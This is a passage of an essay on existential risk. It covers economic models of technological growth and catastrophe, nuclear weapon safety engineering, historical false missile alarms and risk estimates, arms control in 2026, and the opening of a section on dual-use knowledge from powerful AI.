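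Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves X. If X was 1, it falls to 0.5, and the chance of survival rises from 37 to 61 percent. Similarly, the less time a car spends on a road beneath a crumbling cliff, the less likely a rock is to hit it.

People living through such an acceleration might well think it a mistake, because if the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one, faster growth makes the hazard rate rise sooner. But it also brings forward any safer levels beyond them. A short boom that ends with a return to the old path has no such benefit, because the safer levels arrive no sooner than they would have without it.

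Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because it fixes δ at a positive value forever, which makes catastrophe eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long either, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

They point out that this result gives no reason to think δ will ever fall, and that if X is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference. They add that the result applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together.

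### When safety keeps to its own schedule

To show what happens otherwise, Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a counterexample to their own result:

δ = A·x, with x = (1+t)^−2 and A = (1+t)^k

Technology now only adds to the danger, and technology grows faster when k is larger. The variable x is the fraction of the danger that safety measures have not yet removed. It starts at 1 and falls to a quarter after one unit of time and a hundredth after nine, however fast technology grows. A corresponds to what Sagan called power, and the fall in x corresponds to growing wisdom.

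Multiplying the two gives δ = (1+t)^(k−2). For k below 1, the area under this curve is X = 1/(1−k).

| Growth of technology, k | Cumulative risk, X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stagnation) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

In this model, slower growth is always safer. Even complete stagnation leaves a 37 percent chance of survival, because safety keeps improving after technology stops advancing.

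The hazard rate can also be misleading. With k = 1.5, it falls steadily and reaches a tenth of its starting value after 99 units of time. Each year would be safer than the last, but a catastrophe would still be certain to happen eventually because the rate falls too slowly.

The same algebra shows that safety has to outpace technology by a clear margin. If x falls as (1+t)^−s, then X is finite only when s is greater than k + 1. If s equals k, improvements in safety exactly cancel the growing danger, so δ stays constant and humanity is still doomed.

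Some safety work probably resembles x. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, a commenter raised two such arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. The cryptographer Wei Dai had argued that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers more time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people. If he is right, a richer world that hires more researchers will speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work.

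### Why richer societies might buy more safety

A completely fixed schedule is unrealistic, though, because governments can respond to danger. In their main model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore make x a choice. A is now the most that a society could consume, and x is the fraction that it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky form of production or paying for a system that detects new diseases. The hazard rate is:

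δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrificing consumption lowers it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same fraction, the risk doubles. If they halve the fraction, their consumption stays where it was and the risk falls to half its original level. This works whenever β is greater than α, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume. Otherwise, they argue, only a collapse in consumption could prevent catastrophe, and the speed of growth would not matter.

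An imaginary planner chooses x to maximize people's expected wellbeing, and may care less about the distant future than about the present. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner eventually starts to give up consumption for safety and the risk begins to fall.

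Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford to clean up. On this account, the time of perils occurs because humanity is already rich enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay much for safety.

Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is greater than 1, there is a limit to how well off consumption can make anyone, and the planner gives up enough of it for survival to be possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is less than 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate in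 macroeconomics. But economists estimate γ from people's behavior at present incomes, while this result depends on their behavior as incomes grow without limit.

They also run a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years at just under 0.2 percent. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 percent. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not a forecast.

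Their numbers imply that more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative risk in the time of perils comes after the most dangerous year. In the long run, the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes over 170 years to halve.

In the simulation, faster technological progress has a small benefit. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, the hazard rate would immediately rise from about 0.10 to 0.12 percent a year, but the chance of long-term survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who cared mostly about the next decade could reasonably oppose the jump.

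### The risk of getting there

The danger discussed so far comes from being at a certain level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Nuclear arsenals pose state risk because they could cause a catastrophe in any year they exist. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, as when a laboratory creates a virus whose properties nobody knows. The driver beneath the cliff faces state risk from falling rocks and transition risk from crashing, and driving faster may make a crash more likely.

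To model transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with the speed of technological progress, raised to a power ζ. Each new level of technology then adds to X in proportion to speed^(ζ−1), if policy stays the same:

- If ζ is below 1, faster progress lowers the cumulative risk.
- If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. Each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place.
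- If ζ is above 1, faster progress raises the cumulative risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles X, and if X was 1, the chance of survival falls from 37 to 14 percent.

Bostrom's urn corresponds to a ζ of 1. As the commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noted, drawing balls faster makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change the chance that a given ball is black. A value above 1 would make sense if researchers need time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. If all the risk is transition risk, stopping permanently is safest because the later experiments never take place.

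Here too, the case for speed is stronger when the planner responds to danger. Once the planner is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 with the values from the simulation. However, this result depends on the same safety spending protecting against several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment can't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the model exaggerates this advantage, and they regard the overall effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous.

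The two kinds of risk together explain the more guarded conclusion of the 2025 version. As a simple illustration, suppose the hazard rate is a + b·speed², where a is the state risk and the rest is transition risk. The time spent at each level is 1/speed, so each level adds

a/speed + b·speed

to X. The first term favours going faster and the second favours going slower. The sum is smallest when speed equals √(a/b), which is above zero whenever there is any state risk at all. A passage from the new version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes, makes the same point in general terms. Stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks."

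The safest speed could be above zero and still be lower than the present one. Finding out whether it is lower would require estimates of a and b, which nobody has.

### Thorstad's objections to the 2020 draft

The best-known criticism of this approach, in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, concerns an older model that Aschenbrenner circulated in draft in 2020. In that model, society divides its workers and scientists between producing consumer goods and producing safety. The hazard rate rises as people consume more and falls as they produce more safety. Thorstad calls this among the best arguments for a time of perils but raises several objections.

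He argues that consumption is the wrong cause. Consumption drives climate change, but most people who think existential risk is high worry more about AI and engineered diseases, whose danger grows with technology. He sees no reason to expect results about consumption to apply to technology, which is an input to production rather than an output.

Thorstad also doubts that societies can always make themselves safer by moving people and research into safety. More labour alone would not stop a large asteroid, and the technology needed to deflect one would bring its own danger. Finally, he objects that Aschenbrenner assumed an optimal division of resources, although safety is a global public good, which benefits every country no matter who pays for it.

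In a footnote, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that they believe the current model withstands the criticism. They are right about the first objection, because the hazard rate in the new model depends directly on technology. The asteroid example still casts some doubt on the assumption that β is greater than α, under which a society can always make itself safer if it gives up enough. Banning a dangerous activity sometimes achieves this, but a ban does nothing about an asteroid. This matters little for the model's main result, which concerns dangers that people create. The objection about optimal policy remains, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner list it among their own caveats.

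### Free riding and rivalry

Actual policy does seem far from optimal. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001 percent of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the real sacrifice, since it leaves out the consumption that regulation prevents. Even so, it is far below what the economist Charles Jones has calculated would be worth spending to reduce existential risk from AI alone. According to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1 percent of output every year even if future generations count for nothing. Jones's baseline figure is above 8 percent.

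Leigh attributes the shortfall partly to free riding. Each country pays the full cost of its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and people not yet born cannot vote or pay for protection. As a rough guide, the values in the policy model's simulation imply that if governments gave survival only a twentieth of its proper weight, the hazard rate at a given level of technology would eventually be about eleven times as high. The rate would still fall towards zero, so survival would remain possible but much less likely.

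Governments that free ride undervalue survival, but they may still spend more on it as they get richer. If they do, faster growth still makes the safer period arrive sooner, so free riding alone does not make slower growth safer.

Rivalry is a bigger problem for the model. Leigh observes that firms and states have strong incentives to develop dangerous capabilities, which bring profit or strategic advantage, and weaker incentives to develop defences, which also benefit their rivals. In the policy model, people become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them. But a state in an arms race gives up its lead over an enemy when it slows down for safety, and that lead may be worth just as much to a rich state as to a poor one. If so, x could stay close to 1 however rich the world became, and the hazard rate would keep rising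 with technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down can be safer if a policy failure is severe and lasts long enough. They say their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technology, since in their model growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also accept that favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones, as Bostrom recommends, may do more good than changing the pace of all research.

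### The assumption that decides the matter

If most of the danger is state risk, whether to speed up or slow down depends mainly on what makes safety improve. The two models support opposite choices. If technology grows as (1+t)^k, survival is possible only for k below 1 when safety follows a fixed schedule, but only for k above 5 when a planner buys safety and the other values match those in the simulation.

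Some evidence suggests that wealth helps. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs about fourteen years before poorer ones, and Thorstad thinks the Kuznets effect may be enough to prevent the most extreme global warming, though too slow to prevent a great deal of environmental harm. But the United States was already rich when it failed for decades to act on warnings about leaded petrol.

The answer may therefore differ from one danger to another. A society can monitor disease as soon as it can afford to, so growth brings that protection sooner. Rival states, however rich, may need years of negotiation before they trust each other enough to limit a weapon. Slower technological progress would give them fewer new weapons to deal with in the meantime.

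## Nuclear weapons: safe devices in a dangerous arrangement

Nuclear weapons have existed longer than any other technology that could destroy a civilisation within hours. Engineers have worked for decades to stop warheads from exploding by accident, and as far as the public record shows, no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Most of the remaining danger comes from warheads that would work as designed, controlled by governments that may have only minutes to decide whether to fire them.

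### How engineers keep a warhead from exploding

A typical warhead has a plutonium core inside a shell of conventional explosive. The detonators must set off the shell at two or more points almost simultaneously, so that the blast squeezes the core evenly and starts a runaway chain reaction. A bullet or a fire would normally set off the shell at only one point. If the weapon is one-point safe, the uneven blast then breaks up the core before the chain reaction gets far. The US standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that such a blast releases more nuclear energy than 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT. The engineering report *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* also gives 4 pounds as the usual threshold for a significant nuclear yield.

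A weapon that meets this standard can still do harm in an accident. In 1966 a US bomber collided with its tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, but there was no nuclear explosion.

One-point safety also does not protect against stray electricity, which could fire all the detonators together. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs went through most of its arming steps because its fall from the disintegrating aircraft resembled a deliberate drop. A single switch, still in the safe position, prevented a detonation. In 1968 the US Defense Department limited the allowable chance of a premature nuclear explosion to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

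Designers meet these limits by sealing the firing circuits behind a barrier that opens only to a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. They also design a vital part of the weapon to fail before the barrier does in a fire. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories did most of this work between 1968 and 1972, but the military kept older weapons on quick-reaction alert until 1990, even though they did not meet the standard.

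The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons when it set the limits. If each had exactly a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding prematurely in normal conditions, the chance that at least one ever would was about 1 in 33,000.

The United States added permissive action links to guard against theft and unauthorised use. These locks keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. President Kennedy ordered them for US weapons in Europe in 1962. But a weapon must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise, and every extra barrier or code adds a way for it to fail in war. Designers call this the always/never problem. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so they wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. British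 missile submarines have no coded lock, because an attack might kill whoever had to send the code.

### From vulnerable missiles to a decision in minutes

Even if every warhead met these standards and every lock held, a president could still order a launch in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. The codes would be genuine, the crews would obey and the warheads would explode as designed.

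The pressure to launch quickly begins with missiles in fixed silos, whose locations an enemy knows. A government that waits for enemy warheads to land may lose many of those missiles, and perhaps the leaders and radio links it needs to fire the rest. It can avoid this loss by launching while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. But an intercontinental missile takes only about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. In that time, officers must detect the launch, check the data, reach the president and send orders. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that this left the president three to seven minutes to decide, according to a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

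Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish two policies for launching before the enemy's warheads land. Launch on warning requires evidence from one kind of sensor, either satellites or radar. Launch under attack requires evidence from both, which rules out more false alarms but leaves less time to respond. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia follow launch under attack in calm periods and launch on warning in a crisis. If so, the standard of evidence falls when leaders are most ready to believe they are under attack. Nobody outside the two governments knows for certain which policy each follows, and their planners may prefer to keep the other side uncertain.

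Each government protects its missiles by preparing to fire them quickly, so a false alarm on one side could lead to an attack on the other. This risk is structural, because it exists even if nobody in the chain is reckless. The arrangement is also about as tightly coupled as it could be, since nobody can recall a missile after launch.

A country with missile submarines does not have to launch its silo missiles quickly, because submarines at sea are very hard to find and could retaliate even if every silo were lost. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that keeping hundreds of weapons ready for rapid launch does not appreciably benefit national security. Defenders of the policy reply that because of it, an attacker cannot count on destroying the silos.

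### Two false alarms in the United States

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, deals with doubtful signals every day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers hold a missile display conference over unusual sensor readings. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers, and the senators counted four in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference includes the president, and none had taken place when they wrote the report.

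On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically passed it on to other command centres. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the command centres also received data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no launches. Officers began to notice the contradiction within about a minute, and a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighter aircraft took off, and so did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without him on board.

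Accounts differ over how far the reaction went. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to documents later released by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. No one established exactly how the test data had reached the live system. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of testing had not reproduced the failure.

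The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command centres to test the lines. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled them began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed nothing because its data took another route. They still ordered bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, says the order came in less than two minutes. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the screens at the Pentagon's command centre also showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had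 supposedly already landed.

Officers could tell that the data were wrong because the sensors showed no launches, the command centres had different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, such a conference was also a signal to protect the command system, so the Pacific Command prepared its own airborne command post for take-off. According to Hart and Goldwater, the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

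Three days later, the error recurred while NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. A software fix failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at 3 a.m. to report roughly 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive placed this episode in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the hour fits and the faulty chip was producing numbers full of 2s.

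Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are easier to reconcile if one considers that a real missile launch could have coincided with the false alarm. The sensors would have detected it, which would have seemed to confirm the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. In March 1980, a Soviet training exercise with four submarine-launched missiles had by itself triggered a threat assessment conference.

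Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a real warning. The always/never problem applies to warning systems as well as warheads. After June, NORAD changed the format of its test messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting crews.

### Sunlight on clouds and a research rocket

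The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a more dangerous time. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the likely cause. The satellite viewed the US missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural infrared background. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun happened to line up. High clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the sensor, and the system registered it as the glow of missile exhaust. As more clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches.

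Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty only because a colleague was ill, had to advise his superiors whether the attack was real. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had spent weeks debugging the system's main computer. According to Chatham House, a policy institute in London, the rating made him suspicious because he knew the system could not be so certain under those conditions. Radar showed nothing, and he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles. He put the odds of a real attack at fifty-fifty and reported a false alarm.

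Petrov may not have been the only safeguard against nuclear war that night, although popular accounts sometimes suggest he was. He had no power to launch anything, and Chatham House believes that Soviet policy was launch under attack, so the missing radar evidence might have stopped his superiors too. But Forden and colleagues think the satellite's warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and an officer who trusted the computer would have confirmed it. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different angle.

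On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar tracked it correctly, and no equipment was faulty. The rocket flew like a US Trident missile, and Russian planners feared that a larger attack might begin with a single missile exploding high overhead to blind their radars. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. The crews soon saw that the rocket was no threat to Russia.

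President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) gives conflicting accounts. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that aides may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also says the Russians would normally wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

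The rocket alarm was nearly an interaction failure in the strict sense, because the rocket and the radar both worked and a message to the right people would have prevented it. The US alarms began with a testing mistake or a broken chip, much as Perrow's normal accidents do. But if any of the four alarms had led to war, the warheads would have worked as specified.

### Scott Sagan's test of Perrow's theory

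In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used incidents like these to compare Perrow's theory with high reliability theory. US nuclear forces looked like a favourable case for high reliability theory because their leaders cared about safety and had generous budgets, strict discipline and plenty of backup systems. Serious near misses even there would therefore support Perrow's theory.

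Scott Sagan found many close calls, including some that the backups had made possible. In the 1960s, bombers carrying nuclear weapons took turns circling near the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed close to the base. If it had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders might have seen the same signs of attack that the bomber was there to check.

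He also found that the organisation was slow to learn. In October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon just as someone was running a test tape that simulated such an attack. Simulated data also caused the alarm of November 1979, seventeen years later.

Scott Sagan argued that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual because otherwise they would have had to admit that the organisation had failed. Government auditors at the GAO found some evidence for this. They had warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's new computers and recommended replacing the major systems. The Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the test data reached the live displays.

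Scott Sagan's study does not settle the dispute, because every near miss ended safely. A high reliability theorist can credit the independent sensors and trained officers for that. Perrow's theory doesn't specify how often accidents happen, so even a long safe record can hardly refute it. Sagan's evidence better supports the narrower claim that adding safeguards to a complex system can create new ways for it to fail.

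### Estimating the yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on inadvertent war, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes that the other already has. In simplified form, their model multiplies three quantities for each kind of false alarm and adds up the results:

rate of inadvertent war = (false alarms per year) × (chance that an alarm reaches the leaders as a credible attack) × (chance that they launch)

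In a crisis, the model also counts alarms from a single sensor if nobody has explained them when the time to decide runs out:

chance that an alarm is still unexplained = e^(−w/y)

Here w is the time available and y is the average time it takes to explain an alarm. If y is two minutes and leaders have ten minutes, the chance is 0.7 percent. If they have only five, the chance is 8 percent, about twelve times as high.

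Barrett and colleagues had alarm counts only for the US from 1977 to 1983. They assumed that later rates were similar and that the Soviet and Russian systems worked much like the American one. They took one crisis in 50 years as the most likely rate, counting only the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran the model twice because experts disagree about whether leaders would believe an alarm in calm times.

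| Yearly probability of inadvertent war | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The intervals are very wide, and the chance that leaders launch is especially uncertain. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the model starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the occasions when leaders held back. Barrett and colleagues knew of one such occasion, the 1995 rocket. That single case gives an average chance of one in three, which comes largely from the starting assumption. If Podvig is right and the alarm never reached Yeltsin, the average is one in two. Removing a near miss from the record would therefore raise the estimated chance that leaders launch, though it would also lower the estimated chance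 that an alarm reaches them.

Barrett and colleagues expect some of their inputs to be too high, but they also left out many possible routes to war. They advise paying more attention to ranges and trends than to specific values. In the model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts to give more warning of an attack. It falls to 0.5 percent if both secretly take their forces off alert half the time.

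Neither measure changes the warheads. The 1968 limit implied a 1 in 33,000 chance of an accidental explosion in normal conditions over the whole lifetime of the arsenal. Even the low end of the first interval, 1 in 5,000 per year, is more than six times as high.

### Plutonium from a peaceful reactor

Civil nuclear technology has also created dangers while working as intended. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. Like other reactors that run on uranium, CIRUS turned some of its fuel into plutonium. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium in a separate plant and used it in a device they exploded under the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. The government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion, a term that was more plausible then than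 it sounds now, because both superpowers had studied using nuclear charges to dig canals and harbours.

A safety inspection of the reactor would have found nothing wrong, because making plutonium was part of its normal operation. The agreement contained a promise but did not give international inspectors control over the spent fuel. The design still mattered, because a heavy-water reactor running on natural uranium is much better suited to making plutonium for weapons than an ordinary power reactor. The suppliers could have reduced the danger by offering a different design.

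India's 1974 test killed nobody, but it added to the danger of nuclear war in South Asia. Pakistan stepped up its own weapons programme, and both countries tested weapons in 1998. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions for sales.

### Waltz's case for deterrence

Some theorists doubt that more nuclear states would mean more danger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for this view in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, and debated it with Scott Sagan in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

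Waltz argued that leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with bearable losses, and they often miscalculate. Nuclear weapons make that mistake difficult, since anyone can see that losing even a few cities would outweigh any gain. An attacker can never be sure of destroying every enemy weapon, so a small force is enough to deter. A state with such a force doesn't need to match its rival's numbers or launch in a hurry.

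The historical record gives him some support. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly on a large scale in four decades of hostility. India and Pakistan went to war in 1999, a year after their tests, but kept the fighting limited.

Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that run the arsenals do not behave like Waltz's prudent statesmen. These organisations follow routines, hide mistakes and may favour striking first, and they often neglect to make their weapons able to survive an attack unless civilians insist. He thought the 1999 war showed that nuclear weapons had failed to keep the peace and may have encouraged Pakistan to take risks.

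Waltz's argument holds up better for deliberate attack than for inadvertent war. Fear of retaliation restrains a leader who knows no missiles are coming, but it does little to restrain one who believes they are already on the way. His reasoning also implies that the United States and Russia have no need to launch on warning, because both have submarines that could survive an attack. Both kept the option anyway, which suggests that Scott Sagan better explained how the organisations that run nuclear forces behave.

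Deterrence theorists can also point to smaller arsenals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and about 12,200 at the start of 2025, nearly nine-tenths of them in Russia and the United States. China had about 600 and was quickly adding more. Fewer warheads could mean less destruction and fewer accidents, but missiles arrive just as fast. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that analysts kept warning of inadvertent war after the two largest arsenals had shrunk.

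The absence of nuclear war says less about the risk than one might expect. If the yearly risk had been constant since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been:

| Yearly risk | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 4% |

The record makes a constant annual risk of 4 percent or more unlikely, but it barely distinguishes 0.1 percent from 1 percent. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should now favour the lower one by only two to one. Over the next century, a risk of 0.1 percent a year would add up to about 10 percent, and a risk of 1 percent a year to about 63 percent. The evidence may be weaker still, because nobody would be left to observe the record if a war had killed everyone.

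### Arms control and AI in 2026

The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

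In November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, where they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Such statements may ease tension, but they set no limits. New START limited the number of weapons but did not require either side to keep them off alert, so a similar replacement would leave the problem of false alarms largely unchanged.

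Automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if its leaders were out of contact and nuclear explosions had occurred. A few officers in a bunker would have taken the last step. Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because the leaders could expect retaliation even if they died, but it also left very few people who could notice a mistake.

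In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not cover the software that analyses warning data before anyone decides. Chatham House expects more of this analysis to be automated and warns that a system trained in one environment may fail in another. A programmer could write Petrov's rule about five missiles into the software, but nobody can list every situation in advance. The officers of June 1980 also recognised the false alarm partly because their screens showed conflicting information. Software that merged all the sensor data into a single assessment could hide such discrepancies from officers.

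AI might also explain false alarms faster, which would lower y in the formula of Barrett and colleagues. The benefit would last only if governments used the time they gained to make the decision. If they used faster analysis to justify faster launch procedures, w would fall too, and an alarm would be as likely as before to remain unexplained when time ran out.

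## Powerful AI: how obedient systems could still lead to disaster

Software that misjudges a missile warning could help start a nuclear war without disobeying anyone. Yet much of the debate about AI concerns powerful systems that escape human control and pursue their own goals. Even if developers solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers or users intend, and every system did what its user wanted, people could still use AI to gain dangerous knowledge. Competition could still push companies and governments to hand AI decisions that they would rather keep. Institutions that no longer needed people might also serve them less well.

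### Dangerous knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who came to doubt that the world is "friendly", makes the argument about knowledge in two talks, *ASI existential risk* (2025) and *Which Future?* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system that could quickly learn to far outperform intelligent people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Nielsen's central claim is that any deep understanding of reality is inherently dual-use, meaning that people can use it for harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could have had only the benefits. The connection is often more direct in medicine, where researchers who want to reduce a treatment's side effects must learn what controls them, and that knowledge often lets someone make them worse. Nielsen calls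 this a heuristic, and says that whether deeper understanding produces more good than harm overall is an empirical question about the universe.

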